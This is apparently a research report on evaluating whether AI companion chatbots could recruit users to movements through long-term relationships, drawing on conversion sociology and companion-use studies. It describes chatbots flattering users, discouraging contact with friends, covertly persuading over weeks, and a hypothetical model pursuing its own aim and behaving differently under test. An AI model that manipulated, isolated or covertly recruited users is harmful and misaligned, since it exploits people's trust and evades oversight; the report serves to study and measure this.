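# Measuring whether language models can recruit people through sustained personal relationships

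## What it would mean for a chatbot to recruit someone

Recruiting someone means bringing them to adopt a cause, a group or a doctrine and to act for it. A woman who tells a pollster that she now agrees with a party has not been recruited unless she also acts, for example by paying dues, volunteering on Saturdays and bringing her brother along. Studies of religious conversion have found that human recruiters often succeed through friendship and family more than through argument. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now keep up what feels to the user like a friendship for months. Whether they could recruit people that way is an open question and hard to test.

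The suspected mechanism is relational persuasion, which is influence that works through a continuing personal relationship rather than through the arguments in one conversation. It needs an affective bond, an emotional tie such as friendship, trust or love. The bond can be one-sided. A person can feel it toward a chatbot regardless of what goes on inside the chatbot, and an evaluator measuring influence needs only the person's side.

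An AI companion is a chatbot that people design or use for an ongoing emotional relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. An evaluation that covered only apps sold as companions would miss relationships that people form with general-purpose assistants. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who was using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, for routine tasks. When she asked it for an essay, it added an acknowledgments section thanking "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession and asked the chatbot where the two of them stood, and a romantic relationship followed.

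### An invented example

Ines is 29 and has moved to a new city for work. In January she starts talking to a companion app every evening, at first about her day. By the end of the month she is telling it about her father's death, which she has never mentioned to her colleagues. In February the talks run past an hour. She skips a weekly dinner twice, and she gets fewer invitations. When she complains about her friends, the app replies that some people will never hear her the way it does. In March the conversation keeps returning to a small movement which teaches that private savings are a theft from future generations. Ines would have laughed at this in January, but now she uses the movement's vocabulary. In the last week of March the app asks her to attend a meeting and put $200 into the common fund, and she does both.

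By late February Ines is close to social encapsulation, a state in which most of a person's meaningful contact is with the source of influence, so few others can contradict it. The app's remark about her friends is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. An evaluator could use the appeal for $200 as a compliance request, a concrete request made after a relationship has formed to test whether trust turns into action. If the story had stopped a week earlier, Ines would only have changed her mind about savings, and nobody could say that the app had recruited her.

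Parts of the story have real counterparts. Hiniker and colleagues found chat logs in which chatbots told users that family or friends would not understand them. One chatbot said that ghosting someone, or cutting off contact without explanation, could be "a necessary boundary", then suggested wording for ending the relationship. The two-wave study *Living with AI Companions* (2026) linked sustained AI companionship with less human interaction, although people already withdrawing from others may be the ones who turn to a chatbot.

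### Three cases that need different tests

The story leaves out where the movement came from, and the right test depends on that.

The instruction to recruit may come from the operator (whoever deploys the model and writes its standing instructions, which users normally don't see). The movement seeking recruits might run the app itself or pay the company that does. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This was crude and people noticed at once, but a recruiting operator would presumably be more patient. To test for this case, an evaluator instructs the model to recruit and checks whether it complies and how well it recruits.

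Ines may instead have brought up the movement herself after seeing a video. The app agreed that there was something in it and returned to the subject the next evening, and their conversations gradually produced a conviction that neither Ines nor the company had planned. This process, called drift, appears on a small scale in the interviews by Hiniker and colleagues, where a woman told her AI boyfriend that she gives up on things easily. The chatbot recast this as taking responsibility for herself, and she came to see the weakness as a strength. That exchange contained nothing like a doctrine, but a model that treated a user's theory about savings the same way every night could lead to a much worse outcome. A test for drift doesn't instruct the model to persuade. Someone plays a user who arrives with the idea, and the evaluator observes how the model responds to it over many sessions.

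The remaining possibility is that the model pursues an aim of its own, steering Ines toward something that neither she nor the operator asked for. This is the most speculative case and the hardest to test, since a model with such an aim might behave differently if it recognised the test. A model with its own aim should push different users in the same direction, whereas drift should lead them to different beliefs depending on what each brought to the conversation. Even if users did move in the same direction, the evaluator would have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a slant in the training data or an undisclosed instruction from the operator.

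These cases call for different kinds of measurement. Capability is what a model can do when instructed to try, and it bears most directly on the operator's case. A refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, because another wording of the instruction might succeed. Propensity is what a model tends to do without instruction, and it is the relevant measure for drift and for a model's own aim. A model that can't recruit when instructed to might still do so through drift, because the user drives the process and the model may only need to keep agreeing, which takes no great skill at persuasion.

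Real-world effect is what happens to people in ordinary use. It bears on all of the cases and depends on much outside the model, such as how many people talk to it and how often the subject comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how far effect can fall short of capability. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. In one group, the assistant spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation gave it an opening. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Another group had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical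 vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The technology could clearly persuade, but the hidden campaign raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the people it targeted never encountered it.

### How companion products keep a relationship going

Designers can give people a reason to continue a relationship with a chatbot. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on how AI companions should use what they remember, cites a month-long study by Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard. They showed that deliberate relationship-building behaviour by a computer agent can affect how much people like and trust it, and how willing they are to continue.

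Memory is the most basic ingredient. A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so companion products store facts and summaries from earlier talks and add them to the text the model processes before it replies. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companions, describes the result as a relationship with "a shared past". Remembering personal details can make users feel more at home and disclose more, while a clumsy or mistaken recollection can damage trust. One respondent in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* wrote: "I trust AI because he's completely aware of who I am." A chatbot trying to recruit someone could also use a record of what that person fears and misses to choose appeals that might work.

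A persona is a stable name, voice and character that makes the chatbot recognisable from one conversation to the next. Users often create it themselves. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 19% of companion users had named their chatbot, 16% had customised its personality and 28% had told it how to treat them.

Some companion apps also send the first message, such as a notification asking how a job interview went, so they don't have to wait for a subject to come up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in Velez and colleagues' hidden campaign had encountered its message, so the researchers added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. Three weeks later the share had reached 60%. These prompts were mild, and a companion that messages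 its user every morning has far more opportunity to bring up a subject.

A chatbot can prolong a conversation. Hiniker and colleagues describe how general-purpose assistants tend to praise a request, answer it and then offer something further. Companprion chatbots can be more direct. When a user worried about a nine o'clock curfew, one replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt, and another would say "Don't abandon me" in the middle of cheerful small talk. The relationship can also continue indefinitely, while human friends move away or drift apart. Knox and colleagues list this lack of a natural endpoint among the traits of companions that could do harm.

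Training pushes chatbots in the same direction. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of replies, train a second model (a reward model) to predict them, and adjust the chatbot so its replies score well. If people rate agreement highly, the chatbot learns to agree, which is one source of sycophancy. Some developers aim for engagement itself, as the makers of the Chinese social chatbot XiaoIce did. Knox and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that such objectives help cause harmful traits.

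Training for approval may make a chatbot more likely to persuade gradually than to proselytise openly. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from their hidden campaign, generated new replies under an instruction to persuade openly, and scored both sets of replies with a reward model. The subtle replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. This fits the suspicion, though the score is a proxy for what users like and the comparison covers only one policy.

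### How many people have such relationships

Estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on which use is measured. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Only 4% said they use chatbots for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). The share using them for emotional support rises to one in five among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

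The Elon University survey found a much larger number, 27% of adult internet users, because it counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Many of these people have nothing like a bond with the AI. Fifty-three per cent said they do not consider it a friend, and 59% would rather talk with friends and family. The narrower answers are more relevant to recruitment. Of the companion users, 31% call the AI a friend, 39% have told it things they would not tell other people, and 24% would miss it a lot. About a quarter have used it to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. Thirty-five per cent said it agrees with them too much at times, and 6% said it sometimes discourages them from talking with other people.

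Younger people report more use of AI as a companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI this way. Those who had were lonelier, but the survey can't show whether loneliness led them to the chatbot or the chatbot made them lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so social encapsulation is probably rare even in this age group.

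### What a single conversation leaves out

Most experiments on AI persuasion give participants one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot and ask for their opinion before and after. If Ines had taken part in one in January, it would have recorded her laughing at the movement. At that point she had no bond with the app, and her friends were still around to laugh with her. The experiment also would not have included a follow-up in March asking her for $200.

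The bond seems to take time to form. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 people who already had AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, how they saw it had moved significantly closer to how they saw their own companions. A one-hour test would miss that change. The way people use chatbots can change too. Among 331 people who kept using chatbots between the two waves of *Living with AI Companions*, the number who described a companionship-oriented use rose from 173 to 217.

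Relationships with chatbots may add little to ordinary persuasion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations, without any bond, shifted people's moral judgments for at least two weeks, and that the shifts even grew over time. So if someone befriends a chatbot and still holds a new belief months later, that is weak evidence that the friendship caused it.

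The eight-week experiment gives this view its best support so far. Participants had used the assistant for four weeks before the hidden campaign began, and their trust in it had risen slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Yet weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the campaign's effect built up over time. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for persuasion received over twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations offered few, but they were no more persuaded. Those who trusted the assistant beforehand moved further than those who did not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The campaign's targets were also more likely to feel that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

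It is doubtful how far this carries over to Ines. Velez and colleagues tested a general assistant that people were paid to use, and four weeks of trip planning and fact-checking doesn't create much of a relationship. The assistant mentioned its subject in passing, at most once in a relevant session, and did not try to separate anyone from their friends. The study measured participants' opinions about a policy, and nobody asked them to act on those opinions.

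## How people are recruited to religious and political movements

The assistant in the eight-week experiment was at most an acquaintance to the people it tried to persuade. Human recruiters often become close friends with the people they try to persuade, and sociologists have argued since the 1960s about what the friendship contributes. The best-known account is *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), a study of a tiny religious group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the state of Eden by 1967. The paper used a false name for the group, which was the early American following of Sun Myung Moon, later known as the Unification Church. Lofland and Stark took part in the group's life between early 1962 and mid-1963, and interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown some interest but never converted. By the end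 the group had 21 converts, and they had full histories for 15 of them.

### Seven conditions

Lofland and Stark proposed that a person converts when seven conditions hold together:

1. The person has lived for a long time with acute tension, such as an unhappy marriage or a thwarted ambition.
2. He or she sees such problems in religious terms rather than psychiatric or political ones.
3. Conventional churches have disappointed the person, who has become a religious seeker.
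4. The person meets the group at a turning point, for instance after moving to a new town, leaving college or going bankrupt.
5. An affective bond with at least one member already exists or now forms.
6. Ties to people outside the group are absent, or too weak for anyone to object effectively.
7. Intensive interaction follows, meaning frequent, prolonged contact with those who hold the new belief. Lofland and Stark had in mind daily and even hourly access to committed members.

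They compared the process to a funnel. In principle every American was a possible recruit, and each condition reduced the number who remained. The conditions need not arise in the order listed. A man may have had no close friends for years before the group reaches him, but this starts to matter only then, because nobody is around to argue against joining.

A person who meets the first six conditions becomes what Lofland and Stark call a verbal convert, who sincerely professes the belief but takes no active part. Someone who also meets the seventh becomes a total convert, who gives the movement their wages and spare time and looks for new converts. In this report, "recruit" means only a total convert.

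People often grew close to someone in the group before they accepted its beliefs. Miss Lee, the missionary who brought the doctrine to America, recalled that she "could not agree with the message intellectually" when she first heard it in Korea. She lived in the founder's house because she enjoyed his company, and eventually decided that he was right. Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Personal ties could also draw people away from the group. A newly married student had begun to accept the doctrine, but his wife was embarrassed by the meetings. One night he rushed in crying and said he was finished with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and stopped believing it only months later.

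Contact with members seems to have led believers to act on their beliefs. Five people in one town had accepted Miss Lee's teaching for many months without committing themselves. Then she moved into a house that three of them shared, a few dozen yards from the other two, and they eventually gave the group everything they had. An older convert resisted moving into the communal house for 11 months. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later went to Germany as a missionary.

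According to the theory, each condition is necessary and together they are sufficient. All 15 full histories fit, but this is not an independent test, because Lofland and Stark built the theory from the same people. They warned that it might not generalise.

### Which conditions held up

David Snow tested the theory on a very different movement. For a year and a half he took part in Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose members chant to a sacred scroll and try to recruit others. Not everyone he met knew he was a researcher. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) combined this fieldwork with 15 long interviews and a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, of which 330 gave enough detail for most of the comparisons. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies, including both of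 these.

| Condition | Snow and Phillips, one Buddhist movement | Greil and Rudy, ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | Common in testimonies, but perhaps only in hindsight | Set aside as resting on recollection |
| Religious outlook | 22% of converts | Set aside, since most outlooks overlap somewhere |
| Seeking | 22% of converts | Present in six |
| Turning point | 72% had a plausible event, but converts placed the real turning point after joining | Set aside as resting on recollection |
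| Bond with a member | Essential | Important in eight |
| Weak outside ties | Unnecessary | Present in six |
| Intensive interaction | Essential | Important in all ten, according to the text |

The evidence that tension leads people to convert was weak because it came from what converts said after joining. Converts to Nichiren Shoshu mentioned about three personal problems each, and 69% mentioned a spiritual one, such as a lack of purpose. But Snow and Phillips had no comparison group, and surveys of ordinary Americans found much the same worries. Some converts also said they had discovered their problems only after joining. One man remembered thinking he was a saint before he chanted and finding out soon afterwards how rotten he had been. Because his testimony reflects what he believed when he gave it, it is poor evidence of how he had felt a year earlier.

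Greil and Rudy don't reject such accounts entirely. They would trust a convert's statement that she met the group shortly after moving to San Francisco more than her statement that it was a time of great tension. Researchers studying chatbots face the same problem when users describe afterward how a companion changed their minds. They can address it by recording users' feelings and beliefs before the outcome is known.

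Snow and Phillips did find support for the role of bonds and intensive interaction, and they describe how the movement organised them. A junior leader, usually the person who had brought the newcomer in, was responsible for each newcomer. This leader answered questions, visited the newcomer at home to help with the chanting, took them out recruiting and tried to become a close friend. Members believed that a newcomer who lost touch with the leader would probably drop out.

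The count of ten out of ten for intensive interaction is less reliable than it appears. Greil and Rudy's table records no evidence about interaction for the study of Mormons. They also count a UFO group because it required members to make the group the centre of their lives, even though it discouraged them from spending much time with each other. That requirement shows a high level of commitment, which interaction is supposed to explain. The comparison also relied on other researchers' studies, each of which defined the conditions differently.

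Many of these studies treated joining as proof of belief. Snow and Machalek (1983) point out that social scientists often use membership as a sign of conversion, probably because it is convenient. Greil and Rudy cite evidence that Hare Krishna members could be committed to the movement long before they understood or accepted its ideas, and that active members of the UFO group kept doubting its leaders. Belief and action can each occur without the other, so an evaluator who measured only one could miss a recruit or count someone who was just going along.

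### When isolation matters

Most of Lofland and Stark's converts had nobody close enough to stop them. Those who did sometimes kept quiet about the group. One man who was strongly attached to his mother in Germany wrote to her about the group only months after he had firmly accepted its doctrine, and she disowned him.

Converts to Nichiren Shoshu often got on better with their families and workmates after joining. The movement taught that people's troubles come largely from their own past actions, so one woman who had blamed her roommate for their quarrels began to blame herself, and the two made peace. Members also had a practical reason to keep their friends, because every friend was a possible recruit.

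Greil and Rudy attribute the difference to the kind of group. The Unification Church, Hare Krishna and Divine Light Mission, which followed an Indian guru, all carried a stigma and asked recruits to give up much of their former lives. Leaving a job, college or family itself breaks ties. Friends who think the group is absurd or dangerous will also say so, which gives the group a reason to keep recruits away from them. Nichiren Shoshu worked hard at being respectable and let recruits keep their jobs and marriages, so friends had less to object to and might even come along.

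The Church of the Sun, an occult group whose members led conventional middle-class lives, is an exception to this pattern. Its members had few close ties outside the group, but they had apparently never had many, and neither the church nor anyone else had pressed them to give any up. In a survey taken after they joined, they would look the same as people whom a group had cut off from their friends.

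### A workshop that tested people along the way

The closest thing to a trial of relational recruitment is *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), in which the psychiatrist Mark Galanter studied guests at the Unification Church's 21-day introductory workshops. He tested them at several points, before anyone knew who would join, to measure their feelings toward the group, their acceptance of its creed, their personal ties outside it and their general well-being.

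After the first two days, 71% of the guests left. The 29% who stayed felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Of all the guests, 9% eventually joined. The joiners had weaker personal ties outside the group than the guests who stayed past the first two days but left later, though they did not feel closer to the group or accept more of its creed.

Different factors therefore mattered at different stages. Those who stayed after the opening weekend were distinguished by their warmth toward the group and their belief in its teachings. Among people who were already warm and half-persuaded, outside ties distinguished those who joined from those who did not. This fits the funnel rather well. Greil and Rudy note that Galanter's guests also scored lower on well-being than a matched group of non-members, so tension may matter more than can be learned from converts'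 own recollections.

Galanter's finding that belief did not separate the joiners from the guests who stayed past the weekend but did not join rules out only a very large difference, because both groups were very small. Langone (1993), in *Research on Destructive Cults*, quotes a critique that gives the number of joiners as nine. Joiners were 9% of the total, which implies that about 100 guests started and about 20 stayed past the weekend without joining. A comparison of nine people with 20 would usually miss a difference in belief smaller than one standard deviation.

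Weak ties may also have mattered for a more practical reason than the one given in the theory. Someone with a spouse, a lease and a job finds it hard to spend 21 days at a workshop, and harder still to move into a commune, whatever they think of the creed. The people who joined may simply have been those with fewer commitments. Galanter had no control group of guests who heard the same lectures without the warm company, so he could not separate the effect of the bond from the effects of the teaching or the setting.

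Langone also doubts the samples, because Galanter relied on the church's cooperation and Langone suspects that members who take part in officially approved research want to make their group look good. The critique he quotes also disputes Galanter's claim that well-being improves long after joining, because the claim rested on comparing 237 established members with the same nine recruits. The 237 may exclude unhappy members who had already left.

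Even so, Galanter's design is the one to copy for a chatbot study. He measured people's bonds to the group, their belief in its creed and their outside ties separately and repeatedly, tracked those who left, and used an act, joining, as the outcome. If he had tested only the joiners, he would have found that they liked the group and believed its creed, but not that the late leavers did too.

The British sociologist Eileen Barker found similar attrition. In a review of her book, The Spectator (1984) reported that 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Her data covered 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend, according to BRIN, a catalogue of British surveys on religion. Greil and Rudy add that she found joiners differed in thinking and emotion from both the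 other attenders and a group with no link to the church, which suggests that the workshop worked better on some kinds of people than on others.

### Recruitment through friends and relatives

Lofland and Stark noticed that conversions tended to spread through existing friendships. Miss Lee befriended a housewife who converted, followed by two of the housewife's friends, the husband of one of them, and then his workmate. In Nichiren Shoshu, 58% of converts had joined through friends and 24% through relatives. In *Networks and Religion*, a review of the research, Everton considers recruitment through social ties about as close to a law as the social sciences have. Everton cites Marc Sageman's 2004 study of the global jihadist movement, in which 83% of members had joined through some kind of social tie. Sageman thought anger at American policy might enlarge the pool of possible recruits, but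 that generally only people with a link to the movement joined.

Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge examined advice that the Mormon church gave its members in the 1970s on winning over neighbours through friendship. According to the blog post *Networks and Religion* (2014), members were to make friends first, play down or avoid religion while doing so, and only later mention that they were Mormons. Ordinary members, rather than missionaries, did most of the recruiting this way. However, John Seggar and Phillip Kunz found that personal bonds played no important part among the Mormon converts they interviewed. Greil and Rudy give this finding little weight because nothing in the study showed that the converts' outlook had changed.

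Personal ties also keep people in a movement. Stark and Bainbridge studied a group that expected the world to end soon and had formed mostly along family lines. Everton reports that 14% of the leaders' direct relatives left, compared with 25% of those with a more distant connection, such as in-laws, and two-thirds of members with no relatives in the group. The leaders' relatives may have stayed because leaving meant losing their family as well as their faith, or because they believed more strongly from the start. The percentages can't separate these two explanations.

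Figures such as 82% and 83% describe only the people who joined, so they don't by themselves show that a personal tie makes someone more likely to join. Suppose that members of a movement approach 820 friends and 180 strangers, and one in ten of each group joins. Then 82% of the recruits will be friends, even though friends were no more likely to join than strangers. People mostly talk to people they know, so a high share of friends among recruits may reflect who was available. To show that the tie matters, a researcher also needs to know how many friends and strangers declined the same invitation. Galanter's workshop and Barker's survey are valuable partly because they include people who said no.

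Not all groups recruit through their members' social networks. Everton notes that Hare Krishna required members to cut their outside ties, which left them none to recruit through. Two researchers reported that illegal house churches in China drew many members from outside their networks, although a later study found that 90% of rural Chinese Christians had first encountered the faith through someone they knew. *Sects & Stats* (Lewis, 2014) gives data on several new religions in which networks were not the main first point of contact. Lewis adds that a movement's main recruitment route can change as it ages, which researchers miss when they study it at only one point in time.

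First contact with a movement is also distinct from an affective bond with a member. A person can hear of a movement from a relative she dislikes, or meet a member as a stranger and grow close to him later. Snow and Phillips found the second pattern among the 18% whom strangers had recruited. In Snow's observation, such recruits converted only if they then formed a bond with someone in the group. If that is right, a recruiter need not start out as a friend, which matters for a chatbot because every user first meets it as a stranger.

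### The dispute over brainwashing

During the 1970s and 1980s, many people thought these groups brainwashed their recruits, not just befriended them. In *The Process of Brainwashing*, the psychologist Singer traces the term to a Chinese phrase for cleansing the mind of old beliefs and describes the indoctrination of prisoners in the Korean War. Singer testified for former members who sued their groups for psychological damage. Critics replied that nobody had imprisoned these recruits. Langone calls this an attack on a caricature, arguing that the groups' power came from deception, dependency and dread, and that they did not need physical force. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower version, in which brainwashing explains why committed members find it so hard to leave rather than how groups recruit them.

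Barker's attrition figures are the best argument against the brainwashing thesis, since a technique that overpowers the will should not lose nine out of ten people within a week or so. Richardson, in *A Critique of Brainwashing Claims*, adds that the idea suits almost everyone except the movements' own members, because it relieves recruits and the surrounding society of responsibility. That may explain why the idea spread, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. A 4% recruitment rate is far too low for an irresistible technique, but it is remarkably high for full-time membership after a weekend.

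In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day Unification Church workshop under an assumed identity. She saw none of the brainwashing techniques she had expected, but was struck by how subtly and strongly the members' ordinary social behaviour influenced her. According to the Spectator's review, for example, members never left a guest alone and gave constant compliments, telling Barker that she had a beautiful nose.

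This dispute has affected the evidence. Critics of the groups often worked with distressed former members, while those who disagreed with the critics often depended on the groups for access. Langone quotes the sociologist Robert Balch, who gave talks defending the UFO group he had studied and later realised that he had left out how its leaders used social pressure. Barker (2011) describes having been an active participant in the "cult wars" for decades.

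An evaluator can use what both camps observed without settling the question of free will. Deception is the clearest case. Lofland and Stark mention in a footnote that the early Unification Church recruited mainly by sending members to other groups' religious gatherings, where they posed as seekers. An outsider can check for such concealment whether or not the resulting conversions were free, and can also check whether a chatbot hides whom it is working for.

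### What carries over to a chatbot

A companion chatbot can supply the two conditions that held up best, or something close to them. Users form affective bonds with it and can talk to it at any hour. The junior leader in Nichiren Shoshu had to telephone and visit newcomers and remember what each one hoped for. Software can do most of this for a million people at once without tiring. Lofland and Stark's converts had to live near members to get this much contact, but chatbot users need only a phone.

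But a chatbot usually has no group behind it. Greil and Rudy think that converts come to see the world as their new circle of friends does, and a chatbot is only one voice. When a member of Miss Lee's group began to doubt, members without doubts could help him stay. They had also shown him what commitment looked like by giving up jobs and families. A chatbot can praise sacrifice but can't set that example, because it has nothing to give up. If the sociologists are right, a chatbot acting alone should produce verbal converts more easily than total ones. Its users should agree with it in conversation but hesitate when it asks for money or time. Nobody has tested this prediction, and the natural test would be to have the chatbot make such a request and record whether users comply.

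The chatbot can also supply the missing group by leading the user to a human one. In the invented example, Ines goes to a meeting, and the people there can then complete her recruitment. The app would have played the same role as the Mormon neighbour, who makes friends, leaves the doctrine for later and eventually offers an invitation. This would be much easier than producing a total convert alone. However, an evaluator could attribute Ines's recruitment to the app alone only up to her decision to attend the first meeting, because once she has friends in the movement, their influence mixes with the app's.

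The research on isolation suggests that the warning signs will depend on the cause the chatbot promotes. Ines would be easier to recruit to a movement her friends would find alarming if she saw less of them. A chatbot promoting a respectable cause might do better if she keeps her friends and brings them along, and an evaluation that looked only for attempts to cut users off would miss it.

Counting a user's friends may also be a poor way to measure how well outside ties protect against recruitment. The man who told his mother nothing until he was sure had a strong outside tie, but it didn't restrain him because she didn't know there was anything to object to. Conversations with a chatbot are private by default, so a user could have dinner with friends every week and still hear no opposing view on the one subject that mattered. A study could also ask whether anyone close to the user knows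 what the chatbot has been saying.

The timing of the bond also matters. Most converts to Nichiren Shoshu had befriended their recruiter for other reasons before religion came up. A companion that someone has used for a year before its operator begins to promote a cause resembles that friend, while a new chatbot that promotes the cause in its first week is closer to the stranger on the street. Researchers who test only new chatbots could therefore underestimate how well an established one can recruit.

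A person can leave a chatbot by deleting an app, without moving out of a commune or losing relatives who belong to it. In the doomsday group, the members who had no relatives in the group mostly left. A chatbot's recruits should therefore be less likely to stay than a sect's, unless the chatbot has become the person's closest relationship. Giving it up may then feel much like leaving a family.

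## Choosing what to measure

Many of Galanter's guests liked the group and accepted much of its creed but did not join. An evaluator who measured only liking or belief would have counted them as recruits. One way to avoid this is to split recruitment into seven outcomes and measure each separately.

| Outcome | What the evaluator records | False conclusion if measured alone |
|---|---|---|
| Contact time | Weekly hours with the chatbot, from its logs | It has a hold on its heaviest users, though some only draft emails with it |
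| Affective bond | Score on a closeness or bond scale | People who love the chatbot will do what it asks |
| Social encapsulation | The chatbot's share of the person's contact, and a list of confidants | The chatbot cut her off, though she may have been withdrawing already |
| Belief | Agreement with the doctrine | She is a recruit, though she may never act |
| Compliance with a small request | Whether she signs up for a newsletter | Trust has become commitment, though she may only be curious |
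| Costly commitment | Money, hours or friends she brings along | She believes, though she may be going along to please the chatbot |
| Persistence | Belief and action months after the chatbot is gone | The chatbot's influence lasted, though new friends in the movement may now sustain it |

People may reach these outcomes in a different order, and some of the converts in the last section acted before they believed. The evaluator should record when each outcome first appears. If Ines had accepted the movement's doctrine before she felt close to the app, the closeness could not have caused her belief.

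### Contact time, closeness and trust

Contact time is the easiest outcome to record, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the bond. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) developed a bond questionnaire with Chinese chatbot users in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*. Scores correlated at 0.27 with daily hours of use and at 0.44 with the share of conversation that was emotional. Hours of use therefore account for about 7% of the variation in bond scores, and the emotional share of conversation for about 19%.

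Asking people what they use a chatbot for can miss companionship use. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of users showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Some of this gap may come from a broad definition of companionship. How the question is asked also matters. *Living with AI Companions* first asked people to choose one main purpose, then switched to separate ratings for each purpose because so many people had several.

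The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale is a quick measure of closeness. It shows seven pairs of circles, from barely touching to almost merged, and the respondent picks the pair that best depicts the relationship, for a score from 1 to 7. In *Beyond Overlap*, He, Lee and Yao (2026) point out that a passing mood or a misreading can distort the answer to a single item, and that a single item can't be checked for internal consistency. Their version for AI adds pictures of distance, centrality and size. They designed it partly with AI's role at work in mind, so a programmer who can't work without an assistant might score high without feeling any affection for it.

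Trust scales need similar care, because people can trust a chatbot's competence without trusting its intentions. Ines, for example, might trust the app's arithmetic long before she trusts it enough to talk about her father's death. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents, used a single five-point item from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust", which doesn't specify what they trust the chatbot to do. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial, used five items on reliability and competence, each scored from 1 to 7, and measured emotional trust separately.

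Even a well-designed measure of trust may not track influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured moral trust and trust in performance on a scale from 0 to 7, along with how much the chatbot made people feel understood, accepted and cared for. The study found that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. An evaluator who saw trust fall after a warning could wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen too.

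Chen and colleagues' inventory measures the bond itself with 20 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. The statements cover how real the relationship feels, distress at losing it, confiding in the AI, and romantic intimacy. People who saw AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.17. This difference is reassuring but not surprising, since each person gave both the label and the ratings in the same survey.

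Five of the inventory's 20 items concern romance, which lowers the score of a user who feels a close friendship but no romance. If that user gives the top answer to the other 15 items and the bottom answer to these five, they average only 4.0, which is below the average for users who see AI as a friend, partner or relative. The researchers also dropped every reverse-worded item because these items clustered together regardless of their content. As a result, someone who tends to agree with any statement on a questionnaire will appear strongly bonded.

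Hwang and colleagues used blunter items, such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me", and one about feeling an urge to use it more and more. They also found that people's ratings of their own companions predicted how they rated a generic chatbot that was new to them, so a bond score partly reflects the person's general readiness to bond. An evaluator can measure some of that readiness before the study, using the Revised Adult Attachment Scale described in *How Attachment to Dogs and to Other Humans Relate to Mental Health*. The scale has 18 items, such as "I find it relatively easy to get close to others", and gives separate scores from 6 to 30 for comfort with closeness, comfort with depending on others, and anxiety about rejection. It doesn't measure any particular relationship, so it can't replace a bond scale.

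### Using human scales on a chatbot

Researchers often adapt a scale about human relationships to chatbots by changing a noun. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* did this with a scale of online social support, replacing "people online" with "AI chat tools", and warned against treating this as a minor change in wording. A statement such as "someone is there when I need them" separates people with reliable friends from people without, but it may hardly separate chatbot users at all, because a chatbot is available to all of them.

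Answers can also be ambiguous. Chen and colleagues first wrote the item "I feel that the AI genuinely cares about me", and a reviewer asked whether it concerned the AI's sincerity or the feeling of being cared for. Many of the people they interviewed knew they were talking to a program and still felt the relationship was real. Such a person may disagree with the item because she knows the AI is software, even if she feels cared for.

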